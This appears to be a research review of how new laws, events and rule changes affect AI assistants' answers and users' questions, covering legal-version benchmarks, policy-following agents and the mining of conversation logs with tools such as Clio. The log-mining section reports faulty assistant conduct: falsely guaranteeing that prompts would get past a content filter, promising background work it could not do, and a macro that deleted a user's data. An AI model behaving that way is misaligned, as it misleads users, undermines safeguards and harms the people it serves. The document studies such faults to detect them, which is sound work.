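The two later papers differ on beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer spent time on its faulty code. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most productivity from having it, and argue that four days is too short to judge work that goes through repeated cycles of design, writing and testing. The longer study is probably the better guide to lasting effects, although something else is more likely to affect one country and not the others over a longer period. Neither paper measures the loss of all AI help, because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available.

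None of the three papers shows what programmers asked. The 2023 version does report that after the ban, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, which hides a user's location. A ban can therefore make requests in conversation logs seem to move from one country to others.

People who get around a restriction may also differ from those who give up. In Zu's analysis of WildChat, politics came up in 4.1% of conversations from places with restricted access to OpenAI's services and 3.2% of those from elsewhere. The two groups of places differ in many other ways, so the gap is at most weak evidence of such a difference.

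### What the 2024 election result changed

The best evidence that a public event changed what people ask comes from Zu's study of the 2024 US presidential election. It used a method called regression discontinuity in time, which compares conversations just before an event with those just after it. The users, the assistant and the season barely change within a few days, so a sudden change in what people ask probably comes from the event.

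A plain before-and-after average would confuse a jump with a trend. If political anger had been rising steadily for weeks, the average after the event would be higher even if the event had no effect. The method therefore fits a line to the conversations on each side and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff:

Y = α + τD + β₁r + β₂Dr + ε.

Y is the outcome for one conversation, such as whether the user states an opinion (1) or not (0). The time since the event is r, which is negative beforehand, and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. Before the event, the line has slope β₁ and reaches height α at the event. Its slope afterwards is β₁ + β₂. The jump at the event is τ, and ε covers everything else that affects the conversation. Conversations closer to the event get more weight. The result is valid only if the outcome would have continued smoothly without the event.

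Zu placed the cutoff at the time the Associated Press called the race for Donald Trump on 6 November 2024. Election day would have been a worse choice because everybody knew the date in advance. The study covers 4.30 million public conversations, but the event analysis uses only WildChat, the one collection with both dates and countries. Two language models labelled the messages, and the table gives the jumps among US users, in percentage points.

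| Who labelled the messages | Share of all conversations that were political | Share of political conversations with a stated opinion | Share of political conversations with emotionally charged language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | +3.7 | +8.5 | +7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +9.2 | +3.4 |
| Both models, where they agreed | +4.2 | +8.8 | +7.0 |

The tone of political conversations clearly changed. Opinions became more common under all three sets of labels, and rose by 8.5 points even in political conversations that weren't about the election. Outside the United States, neither opinions nor charged language changed detectably. When Zu moved the cutoff six hours later, the jump in opinions shrank from 8.3 points to 2.0, as expected if the change happened around the announcement. Moving it six hours earlier made little difference, perhaps because partial results were already coming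 in overnight.

It is less clear whether people talked about politics more often. Zu writes in the introduction that the result did not substantially increase how often Americans used AI for politics, but the main estimate is a jump of 3.9 points, which is large given that politics comes up in only 2.3% of North American conversations overall. There is almost no jump when using Claude's labels.

The three sets of labels are also hard to reconcile. Every conversation that both models labelled political also counts toward Claude's total. If the first group grew by 4.2 points and Claude's total by only 0.2, the share that only Claude labelled political must have fallen by about 4 points at the same time, and the paper doesn't explain why. These figures are also shares rather than counts, so they could change even if the number of political conversations didn't. Zu found no jump in total US traffic,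 but the estimate is so imprecise that traffic could have doubled or halved without the test detecting it.

Although the announcement did not change the law or anyone's taxes or benefits, the study shows that a public event can show up in logs within days, and that the way people ask can change more clearly than the number who ask. A developer who tracked only conversation topics could miss a change in how people ask.

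### How laypeople phrase legal problems

Finding the questions that a new law affects requires knowing how people without legal training would ask them. Some evidence comes from the Czech Republic, where Frank Bold, a group that offers commercial and free legal services, ran a public experiment from May to July 2023. People could ask GPT-4 legal questions, and it answered with the help of the group's articles. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analysed 3,847 queries from 1,252 people.

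Most queries were short, with a median of 117 characters. Some were a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce", while others included whole documents or email exchanges. About 70% gave no facts about the user's own situation, 65% sought information about the law rather than advice on what to do, and 71% were open-ended, with no instructions about the form of the answer. Users who did give facts often gave far too many. Kuk, who removed the personal details before sharing the data, found their number "staggering".

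GPT-4o assigned these labels and the researchers didn't check them, so the percentages are approximate. Only 129 queries gave facts, asked for advice and left the form of the answer open, as someone might when writing to a lawyer. That number seems low. If the three traits were unrelated, there would be about 290 such queries, and one would expect even more because people who describe their situation usually want advice about it. Either these users also tended to give instructions about the form of the answer, or some of the labels are wrong.

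The setting also influenced what people wrote. Users had to register with their full name, saw a list of the subjects the tool handled best, and got one answer with no chance to follow up. In an ordinary chat, someone who typed "rent" could explain her problem in the next message. Even so, the short queries suggest that searching logs for the name of a statute could miss relevant questions. A tenant affected by a new law on deposits may not know the law exists, and may write only that her landlord is keeping her money.

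### Testing the effect of a statute

Zu's method could measure how a real change in law affects what users ask. Suppose one state caps rental deposits from 1 March, while a neighbouring state with similar residents keeps its old rules. A researcher would take only the opening message of each conversation, since later messages depend partly on the assistant's replies. She would label those about rental deposits, whether or not they mention the law, then fit the two lines for each state, one before 1 March and one after.

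Say that the share of conversations about deposits jumps from 0.40% to 0.70% in the state with the new law, and from 0.40% to 0.48% in its neighbour. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the jumps:

(0.70 − 0.40) − (0.48 − 0.40) = 0.22 percentage points.

Subtracting the neighbour's jump removes the effect of anything that affected both states on that day, such as a new version of the assistant or a national news story about rents. The researcher could repeat the calculation with other outcomes, such as the share of deposit questions that come from landlords or that ask how to get around the rules. She should also repeat it with false cutoffs on dates when nothing happened.

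A statute is harder to study than an election result because people know about it in advance. Legislators debate it, newspapers report its passage, and landlords prepare for it, so questions may increase gradually over months. The method treats a gradual increase as part of the trend, so finding no jump on the effective date would not prove that the law had no effect. For the tax act, the busiest time for questions was probably the filing season, months after the act became law, so it makes sense to test several dates, including the law's passage and the first deadline under it.

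Comparing users' questions in a state that has a new law with those in a neighbouring state can also mislead. Many laws take effect on 1 January, when other new laws and a new insurance year also begin, so a change in questions after that date may have several causes. People in the neighbouring state may ask about the new law because they own property across the border, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. VPNs also make some users appear to be in the wrong place.

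The biggest obstacle for outside researchers is the amount of data. Zu's estimate of the political share used 112,497 US conversations within six days of the announcement. If 0.05% of them had concerned a particular rule, that would be 56 conversations, or about 28 on each side of the announcement. The number would have to rise by about half after the announcement for a simple comparison to distinguish the change from chance, and fitting the two lines requires even more data. A single state would supply only a few of those conversations.

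The end of the Italian ban may be a more practical test with public data. WildChat began collecting conversations in April 2023, after the ban started but before ChatGPT returned at the end of that month. A sudden drop in Italian conversations on WildChat at that point would suggest people had been using its free service as a substitute. The collection was new and probably had few Italian users, so the estimate would be rough.

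Developers have far more data. OpenAI reported 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week by July 2025, so a subject that made up 0.05% of them would account for nine million. A developer could run the test on its own logs and publish the estimated jumps without releasing any conversations.

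## When a change in the law changes the right answer

A legal amendment is a clear case of concept shift, because the right answer changes on a known date. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant could object to the termination of her lease only by signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, she can also do so by email. A language model has little or no training data from after its knowledge cutoff, so a model with a cutoff in 2024 may wrongly tell a tenant that her email doesn't count.

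This tenant gets a wrong answer because the model applies a repealed rule to new facts. A model can also wrongly apply a new rule to facts that the old one governs. Courts generally judge an event by the law in force when it happened. In March 2017, a German police officer who suspected a driver of being drunk needed a judge's order for a blood sample, unless waiting for one would endanger the evidence. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been able to order the sample themselves for certain traffic offences. If a lawyer asks today about a sample from March 2017, the right answer depends on the old rule.

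The amendment changed the answer to questions about later samples, but not the answer to the lawyer's question. An assistant therefore has to learn the new rule without forgetting the old one. Retraining it on recent legal text may stop it from applying repealed rules to new facts, but may also make it more likely to apply new rules to events that happened before those rules took effect.

### A test with German statutes

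Both examples come from a benchmark that Prior, Schultz and Grabmair present in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026). They collected dated versions of six German statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act, and had Gemini 3 Pro write questions about amendments that changed someone's rights, a deadline or an amount. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed 697 questions and accepted 312 for the benchmark.

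In 115 of the questions, the facts occur after an amendment too recent to be in the tested models' training data. In another 113, an older version of a single provision governs the facts. The other 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one of these, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and costs the company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, the limit at the time, although the current limit of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

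Each model answered alone, with web search, and with each of two systems that supplied only legal text in force on the date of the facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that got full marks for their conclusion.

| Questions | Model | Alone | Web search | Dated text, found by similarity | Dated text, found by table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
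| Recent amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| One older provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| One older provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| One older provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 44.2 |
| Several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
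| Several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |

The 40% for ChatGPT-5.1 alone may reflect guessing rather than partial knowledge of the new rules, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a guess gets right half the time. None of its answers got full marks for legal reasoning. It also never declined to answer, although the prompt told it to decline if it had too little information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times out of 115, which explains part of its lower score. The scores for models working alone may be too low, because the prompt told them to rely only on the legal texts provided, and in this setting there weren't any.

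Web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal and made ChatGPT-5.2 slightly worse. The dated text helped every model, but the models often reached good conclusions with flawed reasoning. On the questions about recent amendments, only about half the answers from models given the dated text got full marks for reasoning.

Gemini 3 Flash marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The reviewers rejected questions with the same answer under both versions of the law, so the benchmark contains only cases in which using the wrong version changes the answer. The percentages therefore aren't failure rates for ordinary legal questions.

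### Discarding versions that were not in force

The systems that supply dated text rely on temporal validity, the period during which a given version of a rule applies. They work in five steps:

1. A program finds the date of the facts in the question by looking for text in the format of a date.
2. The language model names the statute that seems to apply.
3. The program discards every version of that statute's provisions that was not in force on the date.
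4. One system picks the six remaining passages closest in meaning to the question. The other has the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents.
5. The model reads the full text of the chosen provisions and answers from it.

On the questions about recent amendments, the two ways of choosing provisions gave statistically indistinguishable results. Prior and colleagues conclude that retrieving text from the right period matters more than how the system searches for it. The table alone doesn't establish this, because the dated systems, unlike web search, both filter by date and search a clean database of statutes. A further test provides better evidence. When the team kept the database but removed the date filter, accuracy dropped substantially, though they give no figure.

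Web search can lead an assistant to the wrong answer. Suppose a state limits rental deposits to two months' rent, then lowers the limit to one month's rent for leases signed from 1 March 2026. A tenant signed her lease in November 2025 and paid a deposit of one and a half months' rent. She moves out in June 2026 and asks the assistant whether her landlord charged too large a deposit.

An assistant with web search finds the state's current page, which gives the deposit limit as one month's rent. It tells the tenant that her landlord overcharged her by half a month. The source is official and up to date, but the answer is wrong because the two-month limit still governs her lease. A system with version filtering would extract November 2025 as the date, discard the new version, compare her deposit with the two-month limit and correctly tell her that it was lawful.

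The filter depends on getting the right date. If the tenant mentions only that she moved out in June 2026, the system will keep the new rule and discard the one she needs. The German questions all include the date of the facts, but most queries in the Czech legal-aid experiment gave no facts about the user's situation. An assistant would often have to ask when the lease began, and the German systems have no step for asking.

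Some evidence suggests that web search favours current law. With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions about facts from late October 2014 onwards than on older ones. The other settings showed no significant difference. This may be because search engines return current text, which is more likely to match the law of 2020 than that of 2008. But old statutes may also be harder to find online, and Prior and colleagues call their evidence of a bias towards recent law mixed.

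### Models that know both versions

Even a system that has every relevant date may not identify which one determines the applicable law. Suppose two Chinese companies signed a contract in 2019, and one failed to deliver in 2022. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes on 1 January 2021. Under the transition rules, the Code governs a dispute about performance after that date even though the contract is older. The older statutes still apply to most other events before 2021, with exceptions such as when the old law had no rule on the matter.

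*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can choose the right version of the law in such cases, using 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the Civil Code in half of them and an older statute in the other half. The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that applied.

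The score for a case is the number of provisions the model names in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court named. If the court cited two provisions, and the model named one of them correctly and added an irrelevant one, the score is 1/3.

All nine models in the main test scored above 70% on cases under the Civil Code and below 25% on cases under older law. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors were citations of the Code where an older statute governed. A test made up mostly of recent disputes would have made this weakness hard to see. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.3% on new-law cases and 13.5% on old-law cases, so it would have scored about 77% on a test with nine new-law cases for every old one.

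A lack of information about the old law doesn't seem to be the main cause. On multiple-choice questions, the models correctly identified which of two statutes a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time, and they got more than 80% of questions about the transition rules right. But they often failed to apply the same information to a case.

A simple hint helped considerably. The weak version was an instruction to pay attention to when events happened, the period in which the law has effect, and retroactivity, but it did not specify which version of the law to choose. The strong version added a short account of the general rule and its exceptions. The table shows scores in percent for four models with their reasoning mode on.

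| Model | New-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, weak hint | Old-law cases, strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 | 9.2 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.7 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8 | 2.8 | 38.6 | 51.2 |

Huang and colleagues interpret this to mean that models default to newer law and that the hint prompts them to reconsider. However, they tested the hints only on old-law cases. A hint that just made models cite older statutes more often would also raise these scores, but it would lower scores on new-law cases. A developer would need to test both kinds of case before adding such a hint to an assistant's instructions. One small model, Qwen3-30B without reasoning, did worse with hints, and its score fell from 29.2% to 16.4% with the strong one.

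The bias is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. Without a hint, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.0% on old-law cases at medium reasoning effort and 32.9% at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 27.9% and 32.3%, depending on effort. Both scored at least 67% on new-law cases at these settings.

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese benchmark, tests the skills that such cases require separately, in nine tasks. Three concern the statutes: when a version took effect, which version was in force on a given day, and whether a particular version was in force then. Four concern the order and timing of events in a case, and two concern whether a legal deadline has passed.

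GPT-5.4 calculated the number of days between two events correctly about 98% of the time, so date arithmetic is not the obstacle. Naming the version in force was much harder, and the best result was 60.6%, from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. In 85.2% of errors on this task, on average, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version or none. This is compatible with the high scores on the multiple-choice questions, because recognising one of two versions is easier than recalling a version's exact name. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas an assistant with a dated database could look the version up.

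### Tests that go out of date

An amendment can make a test's answer key wrong too. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) rechecked NitiBench, an earlier benchmark based on Thai statutes as they stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in its main part no longer matched the text of the statutes. One outdated provision sets the minimum age for marriage, which changed when Thailand introduced equal marriage in 2025.

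Suppose that each of 1,000 test questions cites one provision, and that amendments have changed the answers to 23 of them. A model that answers every question correctly under today's law would score 97.7%, while one that answers every question correctly under the 2024 law would score 100%. This is the worst case, because some amendments change only the wording. But a developer comparing two good models could easily see a two-point difference and pick the more outdated one.

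Limiting a test to recent law keeps it current but can leave it with few questions. The tax part of NitiBench had no outdated citations because it used only rulings since 2021 that matched the latest tax code, but this left it with 50 questions. NitiBench+ instead takes 1,670 cases from Thai courts and stores each cited provision both as it stood on the day of the decision and as it stands now. Old cases would otherwise be a poor source of questions about current law, because 50.7% of the 156,650 Thai decisions checked for the paper cite law that has since changed.

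The team used the two stored texts to test directly how the wrong version affects the answers. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the provisions the court had relied on, once in the version then in force and once in the current version. Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10, using the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination.

| What happened to the provisions | Points lost by reading current law |
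|---|---|
| No change | 0.01 |
| Amendment that changed only the wording | 0.00 |
| Amendment that changed the relevant rule | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 0.79 |

In one case from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The law at the time did not count siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, and a model wrongly awarded the sister the money because it read the current text.

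The average losses are small compared with the models' other mistakes. Even with the right text, the best of the 13 models scored only 5.75 out of 10. Across all cases with amended provisions, the models' verdicts matched the court's 59.2% of the time with the old text and 57.6% with the current one, so the wrong version seldom changed the verdict. These results temper the German and Chinese findings. Using the wrong version is serious when the rule has changed in a relevant way, but many amendments don't affect the question.

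A developer could also miss the error by checking only which provisions an answer cites. When the rule had changed, models that read the current text scored only 0.04 lower on citations, on a scale from 0 to 1, because they cited the right section number with the wrong content. Akarajaradwong and colleagues say that none of the 53 legal benchmarks they examined grades whether an answer uses the right version of the law. This is too strong, since their list includes the German benchmark, which gives marks for applying the right version, and the Chinese court cases, where a provision counts only if it is the right version. Their broader finding, that only 9 of the 53 fully record which version their answers rely on, is more convincing.

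### Government guidance and outdated official pages

Most people with a question about the law ask something practical, such as how to claim a benefit or register a birth, and a government website usually has the answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on such questions, using more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers generated from pages on GOV.UK, the UK government's website. One question asks how to apply for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, led the work.

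According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models gave many correct answers, but the quality of the answers varied widely, especially on specialised or less common questions. The models rarely answered that they didn't know. Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, an error that could cause a parent needless expense. Another small model gave the wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a payment to people who bring up a child whose parents have died.

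These errors show that assistants misinform people about public services, but rule changes may not be the cause. A model may have learned an old rule, confused the UK with another country or made something up. Comparing each wrong answer with earlier versions of the same GOV.UK page could help identify the cause, since a match would probably mean the model was repeating an outdated rule. The test's answers will also need updating whenever the guidance changes, and its synthetic questions may differ from what people type, as the Danish encyclopedia queries did.

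Looking up an official page doesn't always solve the problem, because official sites keep old pages. The tax professor Caroline Bruckner told CBS News that the US tax agency's website has to hold both what was true in 2020 and what was true in 2025. An assistant asked a general question about deductions may therefore list some that no longer exist. People filing late returns for 2020 still need the old pages, so the assistant has to match each page to the right tax year, just as the German systems match each provision to the date of the facts.

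A current page can also mislead. Julie Siegel, the former Treasury official, gave the example of a tax form headed "No tax on overtime". An assistant might wrongly conclude from it that overtime pay is entirely tax-free. Filtering by date wouldn't help, because the form is for the right year. Both warnings are expert opinions, and the article gives no measurements of how often assistants make these mistakes.

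The UK government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the assistant uses Claude and became available in the government's mobile app in May 2026. The government's post *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Many of the remaining inaccurate answers covered only part of the question.

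The 90% is the developer's own figure, but the design should prevent many answers based on repealed rules if officials keep the guidance up to date. It may be less helpful to someone disputing a payment from two years ago, who needs the guidance that applied then.

### Company rules for customer-service agents

Companies also give their assistants rules, such as who can get a refund, and can change them at any time. A customer-service agent usually has these rules in its instructions, so its knowledge cutoff matters less than whether the instructions are correct and whether it follows them. Two recent systems address these problems separately.

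*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) deals with written rules that don't match what the company wants. In one example, an airline's policy offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay "and want to change or cancel" their flight. The airline also meant to compensate customers who only report the delay, but an agent that follows the text exactly will refuse them every time.

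PolicyBank keeps a separate set of notes on when the agent may take each action. Before release, a developer tests the agent and explains what it should have done differently. A second language model reads the conversation and the explanation, then adds or corrects a note. The agent consults these notes in later conversations.

To test this, Choi and colleagues used the airline and shop tasks from tau-bench. In some of them, the answer key contradicts the written policy. Other researchers had treated these contradictions as mistakes in the test, but Choi's team treated the answer key as what the company really wanted. They wrote 30 new tasks that depend on the same contradictions, to see whether the agent would apply a correction to similar cases.

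On the new airline tasks, a Gemini 3 Pro agent succeeded 1% of the time without PolicyBank, 74% with it, and 90% when given a correct, human-written clarification of the policy instead. PolicyBank therefore closed (74 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 82% of the gap, the figure that the paper highlights. When the agent had to succeed in all four attempts at the same task, it scored 48% with PolicyBank and 87% with the human clarification, so PolicyBank closed only 55% of the gap.

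The explanations were essential. When the developer told the system only whether the agent had passed or failed, success on the first measure was 31%. The agent can also apply a correction too broadly. After learning that travel insurance covers more than illness and bad weather, it allowed an ineligible cancellation and needed another correction to learn the limits of the coverage.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) assumes that the written policy is correct and helps the agent follow it in the right order. A language model first turns each company's policy into a workflow, a map of the steps that lead to each permitted action. Before the agent replies to a customer, a second model finds the first step that the agent hasn't completed and gives it an instruction for what to do next. For example, the agent may still need to confirm the customer's identity before changing her account.

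When GPT-5.4 was both agent and verifier, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The telecoms score rose from 19% to 61% and the airline score from 46% to 62%, but the shop score rose by only about two points. A workflow should help most with policies like the telecoms one, which has many steps that must happen in a fixed order. In a smaller telecoms test, the score was 35% when the verifier had only the ordinary policy text and 67.5% when it had the workflow. The customers in both papers' tests were language models, so the success rates may not be the same with people.

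Neither paper tests a rule that changes after release. In the PolicyBank experiment, the written policy is wrong from the start, and what the company actually wants never changes. Choi and colleagues mention new regulations only as a natural extension. Kang and colleagues generate each workflow once and then freeze it. If the company changed a rule, someone would have to generate and check the workflow again. If they updated only the policy text, the verifier would have an old workflow that contradicted the new policy.

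A proper test would include orders from before and after the change. Suppose a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 for orders placed on or after 1 June. On 20 June, the agent should accept shoes ordered on 25 May and refuse a pair ordered on 2 June. An agent that missed the change would accept both pairs, and an agent that applied the new rule to every order would refuse both.

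## Finding failures in conversation logs

A developer often doesn't know where its assistant is failing, unlike a shop that has shortened its return period and knows which rule to test. The answers in the developer's conversation logs aren't labeled right or wrong.

Conversation logs include users' replies to the assistant's answers. A user may object, ask the same question again in other words, or report that the assistant's code deleted her data. A reader can also spot some faults without knowing the right answer, such as a promise to do something the assistant can't do. These signs help developers choose which of several million conversations to examine, though they don't prove that an answer was wrong, since users also object to correct ones.

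### From a log to a diagnosis

A typical analysis has seven steps, although developers combine or reorder some of them:

1. Remove names, addresses and other identifying details.
2. Draw a sample, either at random or from conversations on one subject.
3. Have a language model summarise each conversation by answering a fixed question, such as what the user wanted.
4. Group similar summaries into clusters.
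5. Look for clusters with many signs of trouble, such as corrections or repeated requests.
6. Examine the conversations in a suspicious cluster and work out what went wrong.
7. Draw a fresh sample and check whether the diagnosis holds there.

Suppose a state has just halved its limit on rental deposits. Users correct the assistant in 15% of conversations about deposits, compared with 5% of all conversations. After reading the transcripts, the developer suspects that the assistant is applying the old limit to new leases. The developer takes a new sample of conversations about deposits, including some in which the user seemed satisfied, and asks a lawyer to check the answers without seeing how the user reacted. If many answers about new leases are wrong, the diagnosis was right. If nearly all are correct, the users may have been objecting to the law.

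The fresh sample also helps identify clusters that have high correction rates only by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 clusters of 100 conversations each, and every conversation has the same 5% chance of containing a correction. About 28 clusters will have at least ten conversations with corrections, twice the average. In a fresh sample, most of those clusters would have rates near 5%.

### Clio and its successor

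The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, designed so that analysts could study conversations without reading them. Claude answers a question about each conversation, for example what task the user wanted done. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups, trying to minimise

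Σ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²,

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the average embedding of its group. Claude writes a title and a short description for each group and arranges the groups into broader categories.

To protect privacy, Clio prompts Claude to leave private information out of both the summaries and the group descriptions. It discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model finally removes any descriptions that still contain private details. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions.

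To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer can afford to repeat the analysis often.

The question Claude answers determines which faults a developer can find. If the question is about the conversation's topic, a mistake concentrated in tax conversations may show up in a tax cluster. But a habit that affects every topic, such as ending each reply with an unnecessary question, is spread thinly across all the clusters. To find it, the developer has to ask Claude about the assistant's conduct and cluster those answers instead.

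Clio can also find errors by comparing two imperfect methods of identifying concerning conversations. Anthropic already had classifiers, programs that flag conversations that may break its usage rules. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text and had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés. The team treated Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison, so a disagreement shows where to look for an error but doesn't establish which method made it.

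For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read the flagged conversations. This let the company find and ban a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam, although no single conversation had broken its rules.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers design studies with it. Anthropic (2026) reports a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions but saw only the resulting categories and counts.

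A search of conversation logs for friction or pushback will turn up useful exchanges and justified refusals as well as failures. The Stanford group found that friction between users and Claude was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. In early results from Oxford, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed.

Distribution shift also affected the pilot itself. The outside researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data, an error that is hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

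Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the system tends to exaggerate problems. If asked what Claude did wrong, Claude will name a fault, however trivial, in every conversation unless it can answer that nothing was wrong. The instructions for describing clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a correct answer without caveats may end up in a cluster labelled "overconfidence".

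Cluster size is also a poor measure of how common a problem is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends counting conversations with fixed categories and using the clusters to understand what each category contains. It also says that the published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics. In the 2024 paper, nobody validated Clio's judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are the judgements most needed for finding failures.

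### Worsening sentiment as a search aid

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to search ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had caused the change and quoted evidence from the conversation. Finally, models grouped these diagnoses to find recurring faults. The study used only conversations from people whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

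Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The study gives seven examples.

| What the assistant did | What the user did or felt | Breach of the Model Spec? |
|---|---|---|
| Described the wrong earthquake and insisted there had been no recent one in the user's area | Questioned the answer several times | Yes |
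| Gave step-by-step advice on making a girl cry | Became anxious about getting a reply from her | Yes |
| Promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do | Waited for hours, increasingly frustrated | Yes |
| Guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter | Tried them repeatedly without success | Yes |
| Wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, though the request was ambiguous | Reported that it had deleted all their data | Minor |
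| Ended nearly every message with the same offer to continue, over eight turns | Said they did not want it to continue | Borderline |
| Polished a plea for a gift card that may have been part of a scam | Sent increasingly intense pleas to rewrite | Probably not |

Logs can reveal mistakes that a test might miss. In the spreadsheet example, the macro might have looked reasonable to a grader, and the mistake became clear only after the user ran it. The search found the gift-card example partly by luck, because the judge took the distress in the messages as the user's own, though the user may have been trying to deceive someone. Sheahan classes that case as possible misuse by the user rather than misbehaviour by the assistant.

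OpenAI checked the judges on a separate set of conversations, some from real use and some from people deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Judges rated the severity of each fault from 0 to 7, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of human experts. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, both on severity and on the F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that really contain a fault) with recall (the share of faulty conversations that the judge flags):

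F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The test set contained a higher proportion of faulty conversations than real traffic does, which inflates precision. Suppose a judge flags 80% of faulty conversations and 5% of sound ones. If half the test conversations are faulty, 94% of the judge's flags are correct and its F1 is 0.86. In traffic where only 2% are faulty, 25% of its flags are correct and its F1 is 0.38.

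Searching only the conversations where sentiment worsens reduces this problem. If 4% of these conversations are faulty, compared with 2% of the others, the share of correct flags rises from 25% to 40%. Reviewers waste less time, but if sentiment worsens in 10% of conversations, the search covers only 18% of the faulty ones, because 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 90) = 0.18. Sheahan doesn't report how common worsening sentiment or breaches are, so the real figures could be quite different.

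The doubling may also be partly an artefact, because a judge that sees an angry user may be more likely to find fault with the reply. To measure this effect, experts could grade the replies without seeing the user's later messages.

As a further check, the judges compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and found differences that users and OpenAI's own tests had already identified. For example, they found more problems with tone in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o but fewer untrue statements. This suggests that the judges detect real differences between models, but the comparison can't confirm their diagnoses of faults that nobody had noticed.

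Sheahan stresses that sentiment is not an optimisation target. A user may be upset because the assistant correctly told her that her landlord can keep the deposit. Rewarding the assistant in training based on such reactions could therefore teach it to flatter people or avoid bad news. When sentiment is used only to find conversations, someone can still read them and decide that the assistant was right.

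### Which faults users react to

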